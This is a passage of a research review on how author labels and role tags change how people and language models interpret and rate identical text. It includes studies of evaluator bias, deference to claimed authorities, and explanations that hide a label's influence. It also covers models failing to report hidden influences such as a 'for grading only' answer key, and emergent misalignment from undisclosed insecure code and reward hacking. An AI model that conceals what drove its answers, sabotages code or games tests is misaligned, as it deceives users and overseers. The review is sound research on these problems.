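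Rauchfleisch and Jungherr included a third group that saw both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which stated which side it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it should hide its aim of persuading people. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, half as much as in the other two (*d* = 0.25 compared with no label). Participants in this group also rated the conversation as more manipulative, argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. Because they all learned about the motive, the method and the concealment together, any of the three might explain the effect.

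This is partly a change of meaning in the broad sense, because people who had read the instructions were more likely to see the conversation as an attempt to persuade them. Grice would say that they had discovered a motive and that the chatbot's sentences still meant the same. All three groups used the same chatbot, but people who argued back would have received different replies, so not everyone read the same sentences. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by DiGiuseppe and Robison have the same problem.

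No experiment here compares the developer, the user and an adversary as sources of the same output. Dorigoni and Giardino come closest to testing the user, since Roberta asked ChatGPT for the wording, but they didn't include a note that ChatGPT had sent on its own or one that its developer had prescribed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr come closest to testing an adversary, with a campaign whose aims are hidden, but participants in every group knew about the campaign, and only their knowledge of its methods varied.

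Researchers could compare sources directly by giving people the same chatbot's paragraph about supplements and attributing it to the chatbot's developer, a customer who had asked for a favourable description, or a seller who had tampered with the chatbot.

### Different interpretations behind the same rating

Even that experiment would miss most changes in meaning if the researchers collected only ratings. Todasco and Cesare's readers gave the stories similar scores under all three labels, but when asked how long the author had spent on the same 200-word story, their typical estimates were 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes for an unnamed author and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers thus held different beliefs about how the story was produced, which the researchers could not have detected from the ratings alone. These estimates don't establish that readers understood the story itself differently.

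On average, the label appeared to make little difference to recommendations, because opposite reactions roughly cancelled out. Readers who liked AI in general were much more willing to recommend the stories credited to Claude than readers who disliked AI.

A fall in ratings is just as ambiguous. A participant in a study by Nakano and colleagues learned that AI had contributed 10 per cent of an apology letter and wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." This reader may have stopped taking the letter as an apology at all. Another could accept it as a real apology but think less of the writer for needing help. Both would rate the writer as less trustworthy.

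The participants' comments also include a misreading that no rating could have revealed. One participant, who saw 40 per cent of a reflective text highlighted, thought the highlighted sentences contained more technical terms and concluded that the AI had handled the technical side and the human the emotional side. The researchers had chosen the sentences at random, and the text had no human author. The label led the participant to see a division of labour in the text, much as Asch's students found a union victory or a business policy in the same passage.

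Asking readers whether they understood a text doesn't show what they took it to mean, because people who have misunderstood something often find it perfectly clear. Readers rated the nutrition texts almost equally easy to understand with and without the AI label, but they may still have interpreted them differently. König and colleagues collected better evidence by asking everyone to retell the text in a message to a friend, which 569 people did. They coded these messages only for whether they mentioned AI, and 17 did. Scorers could also check what advice the messages passed on, and whether people who knew that ChatGPT had written the text turned a firm recommendation into a suggestion.

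## Experiments in which a language model is told who wrote a text

Companies and researchers also use language models as model evaluators, which score, rank or check text, for instance by grading essays or comparing the output of other models. Experimenters can give an evaluator the same text many times under different names, in separate conversations so it has no record of the earlier names. Evaluators can also write a reason for every score, which researchers can compare with the paraphrases by Asch's students.

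### Ten labels on the same statements

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write statements and judge them. Each model wrote 50 short paragraphs on "the right position to hold" about each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, nutrition policy and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements.

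Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt named no source. In the other nine, it credited the statement to "a person", to a person from the US, France or China, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

In the blind condition, the models agreed strongly with their own and each other's statements, with average agreement above 90 per cent for every pairing of writer and evaluator and usually around 95. Germani and Spitale take this as a sign that the models are less politically divided than their reputations suggest. But each model had written what it presented as the right position, so extreme statements were probably rare. The averages were also so close to the top of the scale that labels could lower a rating far more than they could raise it. And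 because each topic had 200 statements, many of them must have been similar, so the 192,000 ratings provide less evidence than they would if every statement were distinct.

All four models agreed less with the statements when the prompt credited them to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed, had the largest drop. Its average agreement was 6.18 percentage points lower than in the blind condition across all topics, and 24.43 points lower on the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza). On those three topics, average agreement fell by 14.22 points for Grok 2 and 2.64 points for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by 4.51 points, but the change was not statistically significant.

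The effect depended on the subject. Germani and Spitale saw no such fall for environmental topics, and on Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements credited to a Chinese person. They also picked out individual statements whose ratings collapsed:

| Statement | Evaluator | "A person" | With a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan should be recognized as independent | DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0% (China) |
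| The media should be independent | DeepSeek Reasoner | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Russia is in the wrong in Ukraine | DeepSeek Reasoner | 95% | 15% (China) |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (US) |

These are selected cases, and each percentage is a single rating. A model's answer can vary between attempts, so chance may partly explain any one of these large falls. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the average fall of 24 points.

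### Whether the model reinterpreted the statement

DeepSeek Reasoner's explanations for the Taiwan statement describe the same claim under both labels, whereas Asch's students described two different claims when they read one passage under two names. When the statement was attributed to "a person", the model found the argument coherent but wrote that it "overlooks One-China policy complexities". When it was attributed to "a person from China", the model rejected it because a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China. Both explanations treat the statement as a call for Taiwan's independence, and the rejection depends on that reading because a milder claim would not have conflicted with the principle.

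A closer parallel is the six students who refused to believe that Eric Johnston had written the passage under his name. They also noticed that the text didn't suit its supposed author, but they concluded that the label was wrong, whereas DeepSeek Reasoner treated the label as correct and marked down the statement.

The model may have applied a norm that people from China should share their government's view. Or it may have interpreted the instruction to "rate your agreement", which came after the prompt named the author, as a request to estimate how far a typical Chinese person would agree. Germani and Spitale favour an explanation of this kind, in which the model infers what the author is likely to think and judges the text from that perspective. The label would then have changed how the model interpreted the instruction, but not how it interpreted the statement.

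They also suggest that training may have taught models to repeat official positions on sensitive subjects. That could explain the ratings on Taiwan, but it doesn't explain Grok 2's zero well. The reason Grok 2 gave was that the call for public healthcare didn't fit the American system, although plenty of Americans want to change that system.

On any of these accounts, the fall in agreement is an evaluation change that is hard to justify. The case for Taiwan's independence doesn't get weaker because a Chinese person makes it, and it may even deserve more attention, since that person could be taking a risk. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that a statement against the author's expected position can be more credible if the author stands to lose something by making it, but that an evaluator should judge this credibility separately from the quality of the argument and from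 whether the named author really wrote the statement.

In Loi's trial conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, naming an unexpected author raised the rating of one argument and lowered that of another. An argument for loosening Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing rose from 0.65 with no author to 0.75 when the prompt credited it to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister who had defended strict budgets. The model wrote that his change of position made the argument more credible. In another conversation, an argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was credited to Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats, because it seemed inconsistent with her party's views.

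In eight of the 26 conversations, some of them with GPT-4o, the ratings never changed. The conversations are weak evidence, because the model usually received all the labels in turn and could compare its answers. Loi therefore ran a larger test on five chat models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with a separate request for each rating, and publicly registered the plan in advance. The table gives GPT-6 Sol's average ratings for two arguments about American AI policy, each credited either to the antiwar group CODEPINK or to College Republicans.

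| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

CODEPINK's name went with a much lower rating for one argument but not for the other. If the model rated CODEPINK lower in general, both ratings would have fallen by about the same amount. If one argument were better, it would have scored higher by the same margin under both names. Neither explains the result. Loi measures this by subtracting one difference from the other, which gives −0.301. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each produced a figure larger than 0.05, in either direction, in at least one comparison on a German topic and one on a Swiss topic, but GPT-4o never did.

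So the newer models also react to the match between an author and an argument. But Loi did not repeat the experiment with "a person from China", and Germani and Spitale's figures come from models released between late 2024 and January 2025. Loi's test also had no blind condition, so it measures only the difference in results between the two names.

### Human and AI labels

Germani and Spitale found that models' agreement with a text differed only slightly between human and AI attributions. Compared with naming no author, an AI label lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 points and raised o3-mini's by 0.6. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with literary styles, swapping true labels for false ones shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, far more than it shifted people's.

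Even the least affected model reacted more than people did on average, so the difference doesn't depend on a few extreme models. Cohen's *h* ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with an average of 0.28 for people. These figures may still exaggerate how strongly the models favoured human authors. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage about half the time, and a weak preference for human authors could decide such a close choice.

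The original labels were also unequal. One read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" and the other "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so models may have been favouring a famous writer. Haverals and Martin tested this by comparing "written by an award-winning AI" with "written by a human", and "AI-authored" with "Human-authored". Both pairs of labels produced a similar effect, so neither Queneau's fame nor the word "generated" can be the main cause.

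In a second study, the researchers tested whether the result was specific to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote their own version of all 30 styles and judged every model's versions against Queneau's. The models chose the AI's passage 54.5 per cent of the time in the blind condition, 39.9 per cent with true labels and 65.7 per cent with false ones. The 25.8-point difference between true and false labels was smaller than in the main experiment, but it appeared across 17,596 judgements of writing by all 14 models.

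### The same feature praised and faulted

When the labels were swapped, the models' explanations often reversed too. One of the 30 styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". Queneau's English translator kept to the rule, but GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labelled as AI-written, and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. GPT-4o Mini defended this choice by praising the passage for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative".

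That is a generous opinion of the text and also a false description of it. Language models are often bad at checking individual letters, so GPT-4o Mini may have lacked an accurate count rather than ignored one. People moved the other way. 12 of 31 chose GPT-4's version under the AI label and 6 of 33 chose it under the human label, though groups this small could differ by that much by chance.

For the Cockney style, models chose GPT-4's passage in 9 of 39 trials when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when they were false. The spelling in the human version imitates the accent throughout. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised this "extensive phonetic representation" when given true labels, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when given false ones.

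To find out how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study. Each pair came from one model judging the same two passages, once with true labels and once with false ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5 per cent of the pairs. Three other language models, which did not see the labels, sorted the arguments in the explanations by type.

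| Type of argument | Share of pairs in which it switched to supporting the other passage |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a formal rule | 30.1% |
| Originality | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

Each percentage covers only pairs in which both explanations used that type of argument. For every type, 85 to 97 per cent of the switches favoured whichever passage had the human label.

Arguments about clarity switched least, whereas they should have switched often if the labels had affected how well the models could follow the passages. This is some evidence that the labels mainly changed the models' evaluations, although a reader can find a passage clear under both labels and still interpret it differently under each. The models can't be compared with people on this point, because the human participants chose a passage without explaining why.

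*Label Over Logic?*, by contrast, found that the label hardly changed the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no two labels produced reliably different ratings. The models rated the same news comments as the human participants, with the same labels and instructions, but the people's ratings did change with the label. The models' ratings differed more between models than between labels. GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments an average of 2.68 out of 5 for logical accuracy, compared with 2.19 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

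Improvements in newer models can't fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both experiments, and in the one on literary style, labels affected it more than they affected people. The tasks probably matter more, since a slight preference can disappear when a single comment is rated on a five-point scale but still show in a choice between two similar passages. Logic also offers a firmer standard than style, which might be part of the explanation, but the lipogram had a firm standard too.

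Haverals and Martin revised their paper in September 2026, but they ran their main experiment between April and June 2025, with the models available then. *Label Over Logic?* includes somewhat newer models, but its task is too different for the study to count as a repeat of that experiment.

### Text presented as the model's own

Researchers can also tell a model that it wrote the text. Three of the four models Germani and Spitale tested agreed slightly less with statements credited to themselves than with unlabelled ones, and o3-mini agreed slightly more. There were exceptions on particular topics, such as the origin of Covid-19, where Mistral's average agreement was 98.3 per cent when the label named Mistral but 94.8 per cent when it named Grok 2 or o3-mini.

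DeepSeek Reasoner gave one of Grok 2's statements supporting Taiwanese independence 50 per cent when no author was named, and 0 per cent when the label named DeepSeek Reasoner as the author. It explained the second score by saying that the position contradicted the One-China policy. The label read "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so the mention of China may have lowered the score more than any stricter standard for its own statements. The prompt also never stated that the evaluator was the author, so the model could apply such a standard only if it recognized its own name.

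*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas, each with a judgement presented either as the model's own earlier view or as coming from elsewhere. Older models adopted the judgement far more often when it was presented as their own. This effect was much weaker in five newer models.

The prompt for the model's own judgement differed from the neutral one by beginning with "Note that" and using the word "your". When a smaller test with 20 dilemmas and four models varied these separately, the effect came from "your". That suggests Germani and Spitale might have found a larger effect in their models if the label had read "written by you". Once a model had adopted a judgement, how the prompt had presented it did not affect whether the model kept to it after a counter-argument.

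This is the clearest case here of a labelling effect that shrank in newer models, because older and newer ones did the same task. The effect is also more reasonable than it may look, since a person who has already thought a question through has some reason to keep their answer unless they learn something new. The models, however, had not thought the question through, because the experimenters had invented the earlier judgement.

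### What a model's explanation can prove

Germani and Spitale's prompt asked for a rating and then an explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the rating. Haverals and Martin's evaluators also chose a passage before justifying the choice. The explanations may be accurate accounts of why the models answered as they did, or merely plausible defences of those answers.

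DeepSeek Reasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the Taiwan statement credited to DeepSeek Reasoner itself, Germani and Spitale found that this reasoning moved between judging the quality of the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position. This is better evidence that the model applied a political norm, because the reasoning preceded the rating and could have affected it. But such reasoning can still leave out a cause. Haverals and Martin cite research in which a biasing feature of the prompt changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

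A label can affect a model's judgement even when the model's explanation doesn't mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to choose the better of two texts. They labelled each text with a source, then swapped the labels. The models tended to prefer texts labelled as human to those labelled as AI, and texts attributed to experts to those attributed to other humans. Their explanations almost never mentioned the source. The rate was usually 0 per cent and rarely above 2 per cent.

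When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one piece of creative writing "1950" and the other "2025", swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose a given piece by 71 percentage points, yet the model never mentioned the dates in its explanations. When choosing between factual answers, Google's Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46 per cent of its explanations, but its choices still shifted by 37 points. Someone who read only the explanations would miss most of the bias, and a model that mentions a label can still be biased by it.

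Explanations are better evidence of a label's effects when researchers compare many of them. In Haverals and Martin's pairs, the model and both passages stayed the same, so the consistent shift towards the human label must come from the labels. This shows that labels change the reasons models write, but not that those reasons produced the choices. When a model changed its choice, at least one of its arguments switched sides 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the choice stayed the same. A model that chose first and then wrote arguments to support its choice would produce the same pattern.

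A model's explanation of its rating is also a poor substitute for a paraphrase, because it covers what is good or bad about a statement and may never include what the model took the statement to mean. Researchers can ask for the paraphrase and the rating in separate conversations, so that the model doesn't adjust its paraphrase to fit its rating. If DeepSeek Reasoner paraphrased the Taiwan statement the same way under both labels but still rated it 85 per cent under one and 0 per cent under the other, that would be good evidence that only its evaluation had changed. If the paraphrases differed, someone relying on the model for a summary would get a different claim depending on the label, whatever had happened inside the model.

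### A user or a verified source

Researchers can also look for causes inside a model instead of relying on its explanations. Kumar and Chopra (2026) did this in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to testing a "user" label. They gave models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. In one version, the note began "According to the verified source". In the other, the user wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer. Both notes named the source in words, not through a role tag.

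With the note attributed to a verified source, seven of the eight models tested answered wrongly on between 45 and 88 per cent of the questions they otherwise got right. These included GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, so some 2026 models still defer to a named authority. The eighth model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers with either note than without one. Most of the other seven followed the verified source more often than the user, but OLMo-2 followed the two about equally.

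The notes differed in wording as well as source, and "pretty sure" is less definite than "verified". In the five models whose internal workings could be inspected, Kumar and Chopra also found that a hedged suggestion from a source changed fewer answers than a verified one. Some of the gap between source and user may therefore come from how confident the notes sounded.

To see whether the models handled the two notes differently, Kumar and Chopra examined the numbers that a model computes as it reads. They averaged these numbers over prompts with the source's note, and subtracted the average for prompts with no note. The result is a direction *v*, a pattern associated with a source endorsing an answer. They found a similar direction for the user's note. They could then remove either one from the model's internal state *h* while it answered:

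*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how much of the pattern the state contains, and setting *α* to 1 removes all of it. As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction linked to the model's usual role as an assistant. The table shows by how many percentage points each removal changed the share of wrong answers in Qwen3.5.

| Direction removed | Wrong answer from the source | Wrong answer from the user |
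|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Each removal mainly affected the model's response to the matching note. GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 showed the same pattern, but in OLMo-2 the effect of the source direction could not be separated from that of the assistant direction. The three models that showed the pattern therefore don't treat endorsements from a source and from a user as interchangeable, and training a model to stop flattering users may leave it just as willing to follow a bad source.

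The directions could still partly reflect the wording of the notes. Kumar and Chopra built another intervention from the difference between the two notes and repeated that test with other wordings and positions. They caution that even this intervention may change more than the speaker's identity.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than a written explanation, because changing the model's internal state changed its answer. But it is evidence about deference, and the experiment leaves almost no room for reinterpretation, because the name of a city that answers a trivia question means the same whoever supplies it. The user in the note also claims to be an expert and vouches for the answer, while the colleague only asks for a line saying that the migration is safe. None of the experiments described here credits the same sentence to a model's developer or to an attacker.

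## Experiments in which a message's place in the conversation marks its source

A role tag comes from the application, whereas an author's name in a prompt comes from whoever wrote the text. Developers train models to treat text differently depending on its tag, so moving a sentence from the user's message to the system prompt can change a model's output.

### How role tags rank instructions

A model receives a conversation as one continuous text, which role tags divide into messages. The migration sentence can appear, word for word, under any tag. According to DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of OpenAI's rules from 2024, "developer" messages were formerly called "system" messages. Many researchers still use "system prompt" for instructions from the business deploying a model.

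OpenAI trains its models on tasks with conflicting instructions so that they learn to prioritize system messages, then developer, user and tool messages, in that order. A forum thread, *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?*, quotes a version of the company's rules that also has a level called "guideline", below the user. Users can override rules at the lower levels. For example, OpenAI says that a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one despite a default policy against abuse, but that no user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

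This ranking doesn't settle which of two conflicting claims a model should believe, so only experiments can show how models weigh them.

### The same fact about a user in two places

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether a description of the user affects a model differently when it appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader", and six commercial models from 2024. Either the system prompt stated that the model was talking to such a person, or the user's message began with "I am" and the description. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

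A separate program scored how negative each text was. For each group *j*, the researchers took the range of scores *s* across all the audiences *i*:

*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

Suppose a model describes centrists most harshly when it writes for a socialist, scoring 0.80, and most kindly when it writes for a liberal, scoring 0.10. The range is then 0.70. The researchers averaged the ranges over all 50 groups, first with the audience named in the system prompt and then with it named in the user's message, and subtracted the second average from the first. A positive figure means that the audience affected the scores more when it was named in the system prompt.

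| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

In five of the six models, the user's identity affected the output more when the system prompt stated it than when the user did, and the gap was wider in each developer's larger model. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When users said they were socialists, it described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

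But the two versions differed in wording as well as place. The system prompt also asked the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that followed this instruction would criticize centrists to a socialist wherever the instruction appeared. When the researchers hinted at the user's identity through likes and habits, the gap was smaller, at 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and slightly reversed for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, but the extra instruction was again only in the system prompt. The measure is also sensitive to outliers, because one unusually hostile text out of 50 can determine the range.

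In a second test, on decisions, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Rankings moved further from those given to an unidentified user when the system prompt stated the user's identity than when the user's message did, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the identity was hinted at instead of stated, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hint was in the user's message. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said that the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said so. These orders differ in one pair out of six, which gives a *τ* of 0.67. The first answer was also written in a caricature of Black American speech, which looks like an attempt to follow the instruction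 about identity.

A few replies began with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". The model had misread a description of the user as a description of itself, which clearly changes what the sentence says. This was most evident in Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models may have made the mistake because system prompts often give a model a character to play. The researchers didn't count how often it happened.

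### Claims in the user's turn and the model's own

Much stricter control of the wording is possible when the text is very simple. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant gave conflicting values to the same items. The user might say that a cup is red, while a message tagged as the model's own says that it is blue. The model then had to state the colour. The user had the last word in half the conversations and the assistant in the other half. The score compares how many answers matched each side:

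(*N*(user) − *N*(assistant)) / (*N*(user) + *N*(assistant))

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored almost 0.8, meaning that about nine in ten of their answers matched the user. Most of the 52 models trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length first, also favoured the user. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, scored close to zero, as did reasoning models. Pan and colleagues trained two small models further and found that data on people's preferences between answers increased the bias towards the user, while worked solutions to reasoning problems reduced it.

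A model can score near zero without weighing both sides equally. The researchers read 200 samples of reasoning from two open models and found that the models mostly returned the latest value, whoever had given it. That habit produces a score of about zero because the order was balanced.

Some of the test items looked like "*a* = 57". A user who writes this may be setting a value, as a programmer would, while the same line from the assistant could be an unauthorized change, so the tag would alter what the line does. But this can't fully explain the bias, which persisted in open models when the researchers used ordinary claims, such as "The library's quiet area has 51 chairs". There is also a sensible reason to prefer the user on such claims, since the user may have been to the library.

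Models also treat mistakes differently depending on the tag. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui measured the gap by comparing how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in own turn) / *P*(correct | error in user's turn)

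A model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 28 per cent in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 per cent, because the second rate is 65 per cent lower than the first. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 per cent. These models could correct the errors, since they did so when the errors appeared in the user's message.

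"The answer is 3" arguably reads as a claim to check when it comes from the user, and as a finished answer when it appears in the model's reply. But adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, with the tag unchanged. Tsui found that the usual training conversations contain almost no self-corrections, so the models may have learned that people rarely contradict themselves halfway through an answer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tag from that of the error's position, because the model starts a new turn in one condition and continues an old one in the other. Tsui therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

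In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of an action, such as a change to a program. The action appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own turn just before the request for a rating. The models generally rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, this placement made them five times as likely to approve an insecure change to a program.

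The ratings also became less useful. In a coding test, a working program got a higher rating than a faulty one 99 per cent of the time when the programs were in a user's message, 92 per cent when the model rated code from its own previous turn, and 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

Telling the model in words that it had written the code usually changed its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, by contrast, the word "your" was enough to make older models adopt a moral judgement. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code in the model's own turn, so the position of the text isn't enough by itself. A model may infer who wrote a text from its style, even when the role tag indicates a different author. Khullar and colleagues measured only ratings, so their results are evidence of an evaluation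 change.

### What a neutral message can change

An additional message can affect a model's answer even if its content is irrelevant. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) showed this with eight models in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tested whether a user who reasons badly makes a model reason badly too. Each model made the same numerical decision twice, once with neutral wording and once with wording designed to trigger a common bias, such as underestimating how long a project will take. The two decisions were compared using a bias score, whose size is near zero if the wording makes little difference and near one if it makes a large difference.

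The researchers repeated the test with no earlier user message, with a neutral one, and with one that contained biased reasoning. The table gives the average size of the score for three of the models.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

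The neutral message changed the bias score significantly in all eight models, raising it in seven and lowering it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, adding any user message raised the score by 0.086, and the user's biased reasoning then lowered it by 0.035. An experiment without the neutral message would have shown only the net increase of 0.051, which would have seemed to come from the biased reasoning. In GPT-4o, the two effects were opposite and cancelled out, so such an experiment would have found no effect.

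Even this control changes several things at once. The conversations with an earlier message also split the scenario into parts and included a short reply from the model before its decision, and either might affect the result. To isolate the effect of a role tag, an experimenter needs to keep the number, length and order of the messages the same, and to add an uninformative sentence in each place as a check. A stricter version of *Position is Power* would put "You are talking to a socialist" in both places, followed by the same instruction, and compare the effect with that of "Today is Tuesday".

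### Whether models report what influenced them

A user who can't see the system prompt might hope the model would mention it when it affects an answer. In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether models do this in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave models trivia questions, each with a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong, and asked the models to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on.

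The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four attempts without it. This let them check the model's report against its behaviour.

In one version, the system prompt contained the note "Context: the answer to the user's question is X". When the note was wrong, a small open model almost always followed it and got only 5 per cent of the questions right. The researchers then trained the model to report its influences, using examples with users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and another AI's answers. After training, the model still followed the wrong notes and got 1 per cent of the questions right. It reported the note's influence in only 2 per cent of the cases where the note had influenced its answer.

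Larger models gave more varied results. Each cell of the next table shows how often the model named the information when it was influential, followed by how often it did so when the information was not influential.

| Model | User's suggestion | "Answer key" in system prompt | "Context" note in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 81%, 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71%, 65% | 0%, 1% | 56%, 9% |
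| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11%, 3% | 50%, 1% | 98%, 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8%, 1% | 92%, 0% | 100%, 96% |

Most of the larger models named the plain "Context" note when it had influenced them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro named it nearly every time, whether or not it had an influence, so its reports were almost useless for telling when it did. Gemini's reports about the answer key were far more accurate. The key came with the words "for grading only", so a model that had used it would have had to report doing something it wasn't supposed to. That might be why GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never named the key, although it influenced them in only 8 and 14 cases, respectively.

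Differences between the columns aren't due only to role tags, because the wording changed too. For example, the user's suggestion included "I'm really not sure". The passages, tool results and other AI's answers were all inside the user's message, so only words distinguished those sources from the user.

Training a model to admit an influence in its reasoning didn't help the user either. Zhou and colleagues scored such a model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it named with the share of non-influential suggestions it left out. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer, which is no better than guessing. This leaves users with little way to detect the influence of a hidden system prompt, because they can't compare the answer with it as they can with their own suggestions.

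### Identical code after different requests

In the experiments so far, the model reads a message and responds to it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, instead changed the requests in a model's training data. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

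As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's code the same but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to the same questions, so the insecure code alone can't explain the harmful behavior. They suggested that the difference comes from the intention the assistant appears to have. Giving someone a flawed program is a kind of sabotage if they want a working one, but it is helpful if they asked for the flaws to teach a class.

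The request determines whether the code is a trap or a teaching example, much as the colleague's request made the line about the migration a draft. It changed the code's meaning only in the broad sense, which includes what a text is for. The strict meaning stayed the same because the program does the same thing when somebody runs it.

It's less certain that the model interpreted the code differently, because Betley and colleagues measured its behavior after training, not how it interpreted each example. A simpler explanation is that training changes a model most when the reply it has to learn was unlikely beforehand. GPT-4o would probably write insecure code for a security class anyway, so those examples may have required only a small change, with few side effects.

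*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a related pattern in a model that learned to cheat on programming tests. When its training instructions permitted cheating, the model still learned to cheat but behaved much less badly in other situations. This weakens the simpler explanation that the model learned less of the bad behaviour. It doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because permission also makes cheating a more likely reply from the start.

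Training on the assistant's replies can also change what a model expects from users. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) had models predict a user's coin flip, with one outcome linked to a harmful task and the other to a harmless one. Ordinary models lean towards the harmless outcome. Training on harmful replies in a narrow field shrank or reversed this lean, although all the user requests in that training were ordinary and harmless.

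The coin-flip result may come from the assistant's altered character affecting text under the user's tag, rather than from the model representing users more negatively. Models have trouble keeping the two speakers apart. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that models playing a user tend to write long, polite turns full of explanation, much as an assistant would.

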